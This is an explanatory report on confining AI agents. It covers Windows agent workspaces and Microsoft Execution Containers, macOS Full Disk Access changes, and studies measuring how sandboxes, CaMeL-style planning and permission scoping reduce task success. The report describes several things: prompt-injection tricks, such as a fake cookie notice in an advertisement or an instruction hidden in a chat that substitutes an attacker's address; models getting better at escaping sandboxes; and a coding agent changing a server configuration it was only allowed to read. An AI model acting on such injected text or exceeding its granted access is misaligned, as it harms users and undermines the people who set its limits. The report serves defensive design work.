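OpenAI is one of the companies testing it, and already gives its OpenClaw agents full access to codebases and plugins. RJ Marsan, an engineer there, describes an agent called Androidclaw that the team uses in its chat channels. When someone reports a vague problem, such as streaming that seems "glitchy", Androidclaw can trace the cause, write a fix, post a video as evidence and merge the fix into the shared code. It can do this because it has the team's conversations, code history and logs. A gateway can keep the team's passwords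 away from the commands Androidclaw runs, but the merge changes code the whole team depends on, and a sandbox cannot distinguish a good fix from a bad one.

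## How Windows and macOS are changing to accommodate agents

To confine Codex on Windows, OpenAI had to create two extra user accounts and change the permissions on developers' folders. Microsoft and Apple are now building controls for agents into their operating systems. Some provide interfaces that agents lacked, and others grant broad access after a warning.

Suppose a woman keeps 400 files in her Documents folder and asks an agent to sort the tax papers into one folder for each year. Many files have names like "scan0047", so the agent has to open nearly all of them to find the payslips and receipts. It needs permission to read the whole Documents folder, create folders there and move files into them. It does not need access to her photographs, messages or saved browser passwords. If the agent has enough access to do this job, it can also misfile a receipt.

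### A separate Windows account for the agent

An agent that runs under the woman's own account, as ordinary programs do, could sort the tax papers, but it could also read almost everything else she has.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's programs. The agent runs under its own account instead of the user's, without administrator rights. Users can share a folder with it, as they would with another person's account on the same computer, and stop sharing it later. The separate account also makes it possible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

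The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in her own session. The agent can see little of what she is doing. By default it can use any program installed for all users, so nobody has to set up the tools again. Having to do so was one of OpenAI's objections to Windows Sandbox. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

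A new account cannot open the woman's Documents folder, so an agent limited to that account's default access could not do the tax job. Microsoft therefore gave agents access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature let agents read and change files in all six, and users could only prevent this by turning the feature off.

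By December 2025, preview versions of Windows asked users to choose, for each agent, whether to allow access always, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice still covers all six folders together, so a user who wants an agent to sort her tax papers must also let it alter her photographs, because the agent cannot start if she refuses.

An agent with a separate account has less unnecessary access than one that runs as the user, because it can't reach most of her other personal files and settings. The six-folder grant restores access to the one folder the job needs, but it also opens five that the job doesn't need. The consent rule lets her keep an agent out altogether, but it doesn't match the agent's access any more closely to the job.

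Microsoft's own principles for agents call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". "Ask every time" partly limits how long access lasts, but a single choice covering six folders is not very granular. Microsoft said it would add finer controls before the general release.

The preview had other problems. Only an administrator can switch the feature on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Windows would not sleep while a Copilot conversation was active. When the user tried to shut down, it could also warn that someone else was still using the PC.

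Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out to the host, but Windows keeps its own registry of servers, called "agent connectors". By default, it runs them inside the agent workspace and asks the user before an agent may use one. A server that reads tax forms can therefore no longer access everything its user can open.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let developers specify a much finer boundary. Microsoft released a preview after its developer conference in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on October 7.

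A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists what a program may use, and Windows enforces it while the program runs. The policy can cover files, network destinations, processes and the user interface, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). The agent cannot edit its own policy, so code the model writes cannot grant itself more access.

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent's policy lets it read and change the site's source code, but only read the live server's configuration. The agent may decide that changing the configuration is the fastest way to finish. That can seem reasonable from the agent's perspective, but it goes beyond what the developer meant to allow and could break the site. Windows is meant to block the change whatever the model decides.

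A policy for the tax papers could be stricter than the six-folder choice allows. It could let the agent read Documents but write only to a new folder called Taxes, so the agent would copy the papers instead of moving them and could not damage the originals by mistake. The policy could also limit the agent's network access to the service that runs the model.

MXC can therefore remove most of the access this job does not need while keeping the access it does, provided that somebody writes the right policy. The maker of a general office agent does not know in advance whether a customer will ask about taxes or holiday photographs. The maker could write a broad policy that covers both jobs, or have the agent's harness produce a narrow one from each request. A narrow policy will sometimes be wrong; if half the receipts turn out to be in Downloads, for example, the agent will miss them unless someone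 extends its access.

The same policy format is meant to work with several kinds of isolation, so a developer can choose a stronger boundary without learning a new system. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) set out the options:

| Option | Where the boundary lies | Intended use | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Around a process in the user's own session | Coding agents that need quick responses | Early preview |
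| Session isolation | Around a separate Windows session and account | Long-running work alongside the user's own | Early preview, without an interactive desktop |
| Micro-VM | Around a very small virtual machine | Sensitive data or untrusted code | Planned |
| Linux containers | Around a container in Windows' Linux environment | Agents built on Linux tools | Planned |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Around a whole PC in Microsoft's cloud | Companies with many agents | Available, with MXC support planned |

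The tax job would fit either of the first two options if the agent sorted files by running commands. An agent that had to click through a tax program's windows would need an interactive desktop, which the first release of session isolation did not include, though Microsoft planned to add capabilities to sessions later. The cloud PC protects everything on the woman's own computer, but she would first have to copy her papers to the cloud PC.

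Microsoft planned micro-VMs because research had shown language models getting better at escaping from sandboxes. A micro-VM should be harder to escape from than process isolation and use fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

The general release in October included version 1.0 of the development kit, for programs written in Rust, .NET and Node.js, but the tools that companies would use to manage the containers were not ready. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft had promised it would "soon" let IT departments set policies for process containers through Intune, its device-management service. Microsoft gave the same timing for using Entra, its identity service, to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Until these tools arrive, a company depends largely on each agent's developer to choose sensible limits.

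Some agents already use MXC. GitHub's command-line Copilot runs model-written code under process isolation, and OpenClaw uses MXC on Windows for both its gateway and the part that does the agent's work. In the June announcement, OpenAI's Wiesen said the company was exploring MXC for Codex too.

Developers can run all or part of an agent in a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes running the agent in the user's session and only its tool calls and code in containers. As in Cowork, the container then restricts only what the harness sends to it.

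### What Full Disk Access opens

macOS already restricts most programs' access to Documents, Desktop, Downloads, cloud storage, removable and network disks, and backups, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). A program can normally open a file that the user selects. When it tries to open something in a protected folder on its own, macOS prompts the user to allow or deny access to that folder.

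For the tax papers, this prompt works better than the Windows consent rule because the woman can give an agent access to only her Documents folder. The agent can still change files there that have nothing to do with tax, but it can't open her photographs or downloads.

The prompt works less well for agents that run in Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains that command-line tools get the same permissions as Terminal. If the woman grants access so one agent can sort her papers, other tools she starts from Terminal can read them too.

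macOS 27 reduced one danger of this kind by protecting the support folders of some selected apps. A user quoted by Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, noticed the change when Terminal could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps its profile. An agent sorting tax papers loses nothing by this, but one asked to repair Firefox would.

Full Disk Access is a much broader permission that opens nearly all protected data on the Mac, including mail, messages, browsing history and other users' files. Ordinary file permissions still apply. A program cannot turn on this access for itself, so users must add each program in System Settings.

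The tax job needs Full Disk Access only if some of the papers are in places the folder prompt does not cover, such as a receipt that exists only as an attachment in Mail. But people also grant it unnecessarily. The Eclectic Light Company recommends Full Disk Access as usually the simplest first fix when an app has trouble opening folders, but warns that this can leave many apps with access they do not need.

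App Store programs gain little from Full Disk Access because they also run in Apple's sandbox. The permission lifts the privacy protection on folders, but the sandbox still allows only what the program's entitlements and the user's file choices permit. Users can still add App Store programs to the Full Disk Access list. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found several on his own list, including the image editor Pixelmator Pro and a football game.

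The sandbox can push developers towards less secure workarounds. In *Why can’t sandboxed mac app store apps have full disk access*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer of the CodeFrog app reported that its App Store version could not run command-line programs on the Mac, including an AI tool called Auggie, although test versions could. His workaround was to have the app log in to the same Mac over SSH, a protocol meant for controlling other computers. Users had to turn on remote login, give the app their password and grant Full Disk Access to part of the SSH software. This let the app run the programs again, but it opened up far more access than Auggie needed. The developer wondered whether the workaround was too insecure and considered selling the app outside the store.

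### Apple's warning about agents

In September 2026, the columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse, an agent from Meta, had read his private messages although he had declined to connect them. Meta answered that Muse could do this only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. The Mac developer Jeff Johnson installed Muse in a virtual machine and found that it could open the relevant page of System Settings, but only the user could grant the permission. He concluded that Aten must have granted it, which Aten had not acknowledged.

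Apple announced in early October that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Heer (2026) reproduces the notice in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*. Apple wrote that the permission existed to let backup apps work, and that some developers were using it to expose people's data "without users’ full knowledge and understanding". It expected the risk to grow substantially as agents became more capable and autonomous. It added that an agent that reads someone's messages also reads what other people wrote to them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, noted that Apple gave no date or details for the new controls.

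An agent with broad access is also a target for other programs. *Mac 收紧权限，苹果开始防着 AI 了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr, describes a flaw that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found in ChatGPT's Mac app that September. A malicious program without administrator rights could pose as one of the app's trusted components and use the app's permissions, including any it didn't need, to reach protected data.

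Many developers accepted Apple's concern about agents but not its account of Full Disk Access. Voorhees wrote that only a handful of the apps on his list were backup apps. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, explained why so many other apps ask for Full Disk Access. Tsai makes SpamSieve, a junk-mail filter that needs to read mail but not messages or browsing history. macOS offered no permission for mail alone, so SpamSieve had to request access to everything. Users also couldn't see afterwards what an app had done with the access.

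SpamSieve had more access than it needed because a suitable interface did not exist. An agent looking for emailed receipts had the same problem. Tsai argued that a stronger warning would not help people who wanted an agent to search their mail, because they would still have to share everything or give up the feature.

### The new controls in macOS 27.3

Apple first responded on November 16, 2026, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. When a user adds a program to Full Disk Access, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the program to the protected folders she selects. *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026) describes the other choice, "Bypass System Protections", which opens a dialog with three red "OK" buttons, one for each kind of risk. To turn on full access, the user has to click all three and enter her password.

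Giving an agent access to only Documents instead of Full Disk Access removes a lot of excess access. It can also reduce missing access, because a cautious user who would have refused to open the whole disk can now open one folder and have the agent sort the tax papers. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects that the finer choice may lead more people to use agents from companies they do not fully trust.

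In the first version of this control, an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had granted. Tsai (2026) complained in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that the app had to send users to System Settings with instructions. Apple advised users who did not know which folders to choose to contact the app's developer. A later beta in early December fixed at least part of this problem. Its Private Folders feature lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, according to Pandey (2026) in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*.

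Tsai also wanted a read-only option, so that an app could use data but not damage it. The woman's agent could then copy her tax papers to a new folder without any risk to the originals, as an MXC policy would allow.

Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others. An app with the old permission could send email, record the screen and operate any program. Apple split that permission into an Accessibility setting, for assistive technologies such as screen readers, and "System & App Protection Override", for automation. The user can now choose which apps an automation tool may control. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes an example in which the user allows control of Mail but not Messages.

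For the tax job, this lets an agent look for receipts in Mail without being able to operate her banking app. But access covers the whole program, so an agent that can operate Mail to find a receipt can also use it to send or delete messages.

Users can also make an app ask every time it needs access, which limits how long an agent can use that access but stops its work until somebody answers. An indicator also appears in the menu bar whenever one app controls another through the override. It doesn't restrict what apps can do, but it could help someone notice an agent doing something unexpected. However, John Gruber, who writes about Apple, found that trusted utilities kept the indicator on permanently, and he feared that this would make him miss real misuse.

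### Complaints about the prompts

Apple says the dialogs are long so that people understand that such access puts all the data on their Mac at risk. Programs that already have permission keep it. Developers of backup and assistive software can apply for entitlements that let new users skip the extra steps.

Other developers object that the warnings are wrong for their products. Maccy, a clipboard manager, needs the override only to simulate the keystroke for "paste", because macOS gives apps no other way to do it, but users must still approve control of the whole Mac. Tsai (2026) records in *System & App Protection Override* that another developer, Wojciech Kulik, counted nine clicks to grant the permission and called some of the dialog's statements false. ifanr reported that the developer of Clop, which compresses images, told Reddit users that the warnings made it look as if his app wanted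 to export people's messages.

These apps need better interfaces more than better warnings. If macOS had a permission just for pasting, Maccy could request that and lose nothing. Without one, users who click through the dialogs still give Maccy the same broad access, while those who are frightened off can't use the pasting feature. Frequent warnings may also lose their effect, as permission requests did in Claude Code. Heer raised this concern about small utilities that must request sweeping permissions.

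Developers are more suspicious of Apple because it competes with them. Siri can reach much of the same personal data without these dialogs, and users have to exclude any apps they don't want it to access. Heer does not think Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but he expects ordinary users to prefer an assistant that needs no setup to one that comes with a page of red buttons. Security companies that compete with Microsoft's Defender have a similar worry.

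The dialogs are most awkward for people who have already isolated their agents by other means. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that he could not leave an agent to build iPhone apps unattended, even on an empty Mac with no data to protect.

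## How much task success agents lose when their access is restricted

Researchers measure how much task success an agent loses by giving it the same tasks with and without a restriction. The losses they found range from almost nothing to more than half of the tasks, depending heavily on whether the restriction blocks something the tasks need. Anthropic's sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, but that figure does not measure how much work the agent still finishes.

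### Coding agents on a locked-down computer

The most direct test comes from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by running commands in a Linux container. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three settings:

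- In the open setting, the agent ran as root, the Linux administrator, with full network access and permission to write anywhere.
- In the ordinary-user setting, it lost only its administrator rights.
- In the strict setting, it could also reach only about 205 approved internet domains and write only to its workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders.

Linux enforced these limits. Nobody told the agents about them, so they found out from error messages.

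Every agent succeeded less often in the strict setting. Grok 4.5 lost the least, falling from 82.0% of attempts to 74.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most, 18.3 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9% to 53.9%. But Grok's cost per task rose by 167%, compared with 16% for Luna. A poorly matched harness can reduce success more than a strict boundary does. Moving Luna from Codex to Grok's harness cut its success rate to 34.5% even without restrictions.

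Seven tasks became impossible. One needed a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and would become possible if the site were added to the approved list. The other six required changes to protected system folders, such as installing a program where every user can run it. These changes take effect outside the boundary, so a boundary that protects those folders also prevents the tasks.

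Davidovich and colleagues found a permitted solution to each of the other 82 tasks, confirming that they were all still possible. Average success on these tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose published solutions no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. A company could therefore estimate its losses before running an agent by checking which known solutions its policy breaks.

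The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. Most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or produced a wrong solution. One task required a statistics package for the programming language R, but the strict setting blocked R's main download site. The agents tried one site after another until they found a copy in an approved Ubuntu repository. Nearly all then calculated the right averages. But each had put the package in a private folder where a new R session could not find it, so all 36 attempts failed. Without restrictions, 88.9% of attempts had succeeded. WinZip's menu extension failed for much the same reason under application virtualization.

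Workarounds also cost money, even when they succeed. In a separate test of 100 runs per setting, Luna built a compiler about 84% of the time with or without the restrictions, but the median cost nearly tripled with them. Under the restrictions, Luna usually had to build the tools it needed from source code instead of installing them.

Losing administrator rights alone accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on the 82 tasks. Many of the published solutions install system software as root, which is less common when an agent edits a project on a developer's laptop. The other 1.8 points may understate the effect of file and network limits, because a task that already fails without root cannot fail again. The agents could also still read every file and reach approved domains, including GitHub and the main sites for downloading software libraries. Codex's default of no network access would probably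 reduce success more on these tasks.

About a third of the strict runs with complete records had at least one refusal. Davidovich and colleagues did not separate refusals that blocked a necessary step from those that blocked an unnecessary one, so their data don't show how often access was wrongly refused.

A policy can also be so strict that an agent can't complete a harmless task. In a very small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an agent in the OpenShell sandbox completed such a task in both runs under a permissive policy. It failed in both runs under a policy that blocked the network and made most of the working folder read-only.

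### Restricting what an agent does with untrusted text

Some restrictions leave all of an agent's tools available but limit what it may do after reading untrusted text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SEAgent, which labels each tool by its sensitivity and by whether its information comes from an unchecked outside source. SEAgent also tracks how information moves between tools. An agent may search the web and may unlock a door, but SEAgent stops it from unlocking the door after a web search that could have influenced that action.

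Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. They compared it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool its own isolated model while a central model plans the work. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the tools, and people checked the labels. "Correct" in the table is the percentage of tool calls that matched the reference answer, including their details.

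| Tools needed | Correct, no protection | Correct, SEAgent | Correct, IsolateGPT | Harmless tasks denied, SEAgent | Harmless tasks denied, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 54.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 37.3% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 37.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

SEAgent beat the unprotected agent in two of the three rows, probably by chance. It wrongly denied only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled as an unchecked source, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that would also let some injected instructions through.

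A second test used API-Bank's original multi-turn conversations, with SEAgent's memory turned on. Average correctness was 73.0% without SEAgent and 68.3% with it. On tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. On two other benchmarks, none of the attacks succeeded against SEAgent.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, is stricter. It fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to look up Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

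1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records where the address came from and who may see it, then checks the security rules before it sends anything.

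An instruction hidden in the chat cannot add a step, because the plan already exists. It could still make the second model return an attacker's address, so a rule might forbid sending messages to any address taken from untrusted text. But if Bob's real address appears only in the chat, the same rule blocks the message the user wanted.

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces results from the original CaMeL evaluation. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL's success ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in the office setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half of the tasks in three settings but only 1.4% in travel. Only one of more than 1,900 attacks succeeded. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL lowered success by several points in the original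 evaluation and used 2.8 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

Later tests found much larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

Much of CaMeL's loss may come from its security rules rather than its fixed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking attempts with each of two models when its rules were on. Randori, a competing agent that enforces its own rules on information flow, completed about twice as many. With its rules off, CaMeL did about as well as Randori.

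Task success also depends on how the tools' output formats are described. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's format by looking at its output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed written descriptions of these formats to reach reasonable success. This part of the loss comes from missing descriptions, which developers can write once for each set of tools.

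### Why acting through a screen loses more

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots, then clicks and types as a person would. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of agent and tests it on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

Without CaMeL and limited to 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark could score properly. When Claude read the screen for CaMeL's planner, the system solved 31 of those 109 tasks (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

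The paper's headline figure, 57%, applies only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. The 28% is closer to what a user would get, but it somewhat exaggerates the loss. Foerster and colleagues chose the 109 tasks because Claude had already solved them, and it would probably fail some of them on a second try even without the restrictions.

On first attempts, UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 60 of the 339 tasks without CaMeL and 51 with it. The paper reports that CaMeL improved the model's results by 19%, but that comparison gives CaMeL three attempts and the unprotected model one.

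Fixing a plan in advance is harder when an agent works through a screen. A tool for sending email has named inputs and does one thing, so the planner can call it without seeing anything. A click's effect depends on what is on the screen. The planner is not allowed to see the screen, so its plan must cover many possibilities, such as a browser that is already open, a cookie notice covering the page or a click that did not work. An average AgentDojo plan had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branch points, while an average OSWorld plan had 41.1 and 39.7. If the screen shows something the plan does not cover, the task may fail.

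Security rules for clicks are also hard to write. Foerster and colleagues note that the same click could log a user in or delete data, depending on where it lands. Christodorescu and colleagues call rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle, and describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages a browser sends to websites, where an action's meaning is clearer. This does not help with desktop programs that send no such messages.

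Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's rules about data. Their version enforces less than the original and still lost many tasks. An attacker can exploit the gap by putting a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the fake one. The researchers tried two extra checks against this trick. One caught 6 of 10 attacks but wrongly stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the other caught 5 and wrongly stopped 3.

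AgentDojo and OSWorld have different tasks, and researchers tested different models on them, so the gap between their results does not measure how much task success agents lose by using a screen. Better planning may also reduce that loss. On a sample of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 as the planner, while the weakest of the nine planners solved 4. These are all 2025 models, and stronger ones might foresee more of what can appear on the screen.

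### Lost tasks against excess access removed

Most of these experiments measure lost success or blocked attacks, but not how much excess access the restriction removed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this on tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

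Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 tasks to predict a task's permissions from its description, then tested it on another 100. The agent would get a permission only if the model predicted it and the department's rules allowed it.

The riskiest permissions count for three points, medium ones for two and the least risky for one. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points of access. The averages for the 100 test tasks work out as follows:

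- The system removed 26.15 of the 31 points, or 84.4%, and left 4.85.
- About 0.53 of the remaining points were access that the task did not need.
- The agent therefore kept about 4.32 points of access that it did need.
- But 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission that they needed. Each of these was worth at least one point, so the tasks needed at least 4.55 points on average.
- At the start, therefore, at most about 26.45 of the 31 points were excess access, and the system removed about 98% of that excess.

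Suppose an agent with full access would complete 80 of the 100 tasks. If every task with a missing permission fails, and those tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, the agent will complete about 62, so removing nearly all of the excess access would reduce the number of completed tasks by about 18. If the harness can ask a person for the missing permission, the agent might still complete all 80, but it will interrupt somebody on up to 23 tasks. Noyan scored only the permissions and did not run an agent, so the actual loss is unknown.

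The department rules removed only 27.9% of the access on their own. Most of the benefit came from fitting permissions to the task.

Noyan also varied how readily the system granted a permission, and tried Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of RoBERTa. These results leave out the department rules:

| Model and setting | Tasks with every permission they needed | Average excess access left, in points |
|---|---|---|
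| RoBERTa, strictest | 73% | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 79% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, loosest | 84% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | 89% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 90% | 2.88 |

Loosening Haiku's setting in the last row helped one more task in a hundred but more than doubled the excess access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and average at least 90% correct grants. No setting met both conditions.

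A better model might not solve this, because some permissions are too broad. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and confidential records. It made up about a third of the excess access that remained under RoBERTa's recommended setting. Mac apps such as SpamSieve had a similar problem when macOS offered no permission for mail alone.

Rules against risky combinations of permissions caused more wrong denials. One rule stopped an agent from making web requests if it also had permission to read uploaded files. Without the model to narrow the permissions first, this rule blocked 28 of 90 tasks in the data department. All 28 needed the web, but none needed an uploaded file. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, though this has not been tested.

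### Teaching an agent to use less access

Training can also make an agent leave some of its access unused. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,500 tasks, rewarding it for finishing a task and penalizing it for using more authority than the task needed.

In the best of three training runs, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5% on 500 new artificial tasks similar to the training material. Most of this 34-point gain came from completing more tasks, since the share that succeeded but used excess authority fell by less than 4 points, from 4.56% to 0.79%.

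The same model showed almost no improvement on ToolPrivBench, an outside test with 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers an ordinary tool and a more powerful one, and either can do the job. The model chose the more powerful tool in about 45% of cases both before and after training.

Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them based on this kind of choice. Its use of the more powerful tool fell from 45.04% to 38.05%. It also completed more scenarios, 533 instead of 514, so the drop wasn't just a result of the model doing less. When they added an instruction to use the least privilege, the rate fell to 26.7%, and the model completed 532 scenarios.

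These results suggest that training can eliminate some use of excess access without reducing task success. But the agent still has that access and could use it if misled by a prompt injection. Tu and Tu recommend their training as an addition to sandboxes and permission checks, not as a replacement.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers choose benchmark tasks that can run in a test environment. Every Terminal-Bench task works in a container, so the benchmark excludes jobs that need an office scanner, a Mac app or a customer's live database. Testing App-V only on programs already known to run in it would also turn up few failures. The losses on Terminal-Bench therefore understate how much task success agents would lose to isolation across all the work people might give them.

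AgentDojo's tasks may also be too predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares defenses on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change more as the agent works. In tests with attacks, the strongest defense, a specially trained model called Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks but 53.4% of the new ones. An unprotected GPT-4o completed about half of each set.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a defense that can hold back an agent's effects at the system boundary. When there was no attack, an agent using the model Qwen3.6-35B completed 84.6% of tasks with the defense and 87.0% without it. On open-ended tasks under attack, it completed 37.1% with the defense and 55.5% without it. Tasks that had to continue after one held effect kept 90% of their success, but those with two or more kept 62%. Long jobs with many outside effects may therefore lose more than short ones.

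Other features of the tests exaggerate the losses. The agents in Davidovich and colleagues' experiment did not know the rules and could not ask for an exception, whereas Codex and Claude Code can. Some of the benchmark's checks also looked for a program only in its usual system folder. As a result, every agent in the strict setting scored zero on one task. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the check to accept a working copy in the agent's own folder, 80.6% of those attempts passed.

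A fuller experiment would take tasks from people's real work, including some that need a particular device, an installed program or a logged-in account. The same agent would attempt each task on a resettable copy of a real machine with full access, in a sandbox, and in a sandbox with someone available to approve requests. The researchers would need to count completed tasks, interruptions, refusals that blocked a necessary step, and the access each setting allowed but the task did not need.

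## Does the limit on ordinary software carry over to agents?

A virus checker has to delete real files to be useful, and many of the jobs people give to AI agents also require real changes. An agent that pays a bill has to move money out of a real account, because a simulated payment doesn't pay the supplier.

The argument that agents face the same limit rests on three claims:

1. Much useful agent work requires outside effects like that payment.
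2. A boundary that lets an agent change a thing does not protect that thing from the agent.
3. Often nobody can list in advance the access a task will need.

If the first two claims are true, containing an agent means either giving up tasks with outside effects or leaving exposed whatever those tasks change. If the third is also true, containment causes problems even for tasks without outside effects, because a boundary set before the work starts will be too tight for some tasks and too loose for others. Better forecasts of what each task needs could reduce that mismatch, but a bank account would still be exposed to an agent that has to make payments from it.

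Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an earlier, broader form of the argument. It responds to a proposal to confine AIs to giving advice, which people would then check and carry out. Branwen argues that these "tool AIs" will lose out to "agent AIs" that act on their own. One reason is speed. If the person who approves each decision accounts for half the time it takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. Branwen also argues that AIs become more intelligent by acting, for instance by choosing which data to learn from.

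Sandboxing slows an agent whenever a person has to approve a step. It affects the agent's intelligence less, since limiting access to someone's mailbox does not stop developers from training the AI well.

### Working on copies

An agent can avoid many outside effects by working on a copy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, so that undoing a failure is practical. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitHub's coding agent can put its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the project, but not directly on the main one. Damage to the copy reaches the real project only if somebody merges it.

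The project is then only as safe as the review before the merge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes to many files. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which developers merged proposed changes faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, when an AI had helped write them. Those changes may have been simpler, so the difference does not prove that the reviewers were careless.

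Reviewing the finished code also misses what the agent did while writing it. A command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading sensitive files and using the internet, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still did so.

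An agent can't do some tasks on a copy, such as paying a supplier, which requires the real bank account. The agent can prepare the payment for a person to send, but then the person has to be there, and the agent saves less time. If an agent takes 10 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 50 minutes to check it, even an agent that took no time would shorten the job by only a sixth.

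Copying therefore delays the outside effect rather than removing it. The delay is still a large improvement when people can check the result quickly, because the original changes at a single moment and somebody can refuse the change beforehand.

### Granting less

Even if a boundary cannot protect what it lets an agent change, people can limit the agent's permission to certain objects, actions and times. Cowork, for example, can connect a folder without allowing deletion. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an agent that prepares for meetings by reading email, which needs a tool for reading messages but not one for writing them. *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026) describes keeping important keys in a password vault, a kind of broker that generally lets the agents use the keys without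 seeing them.

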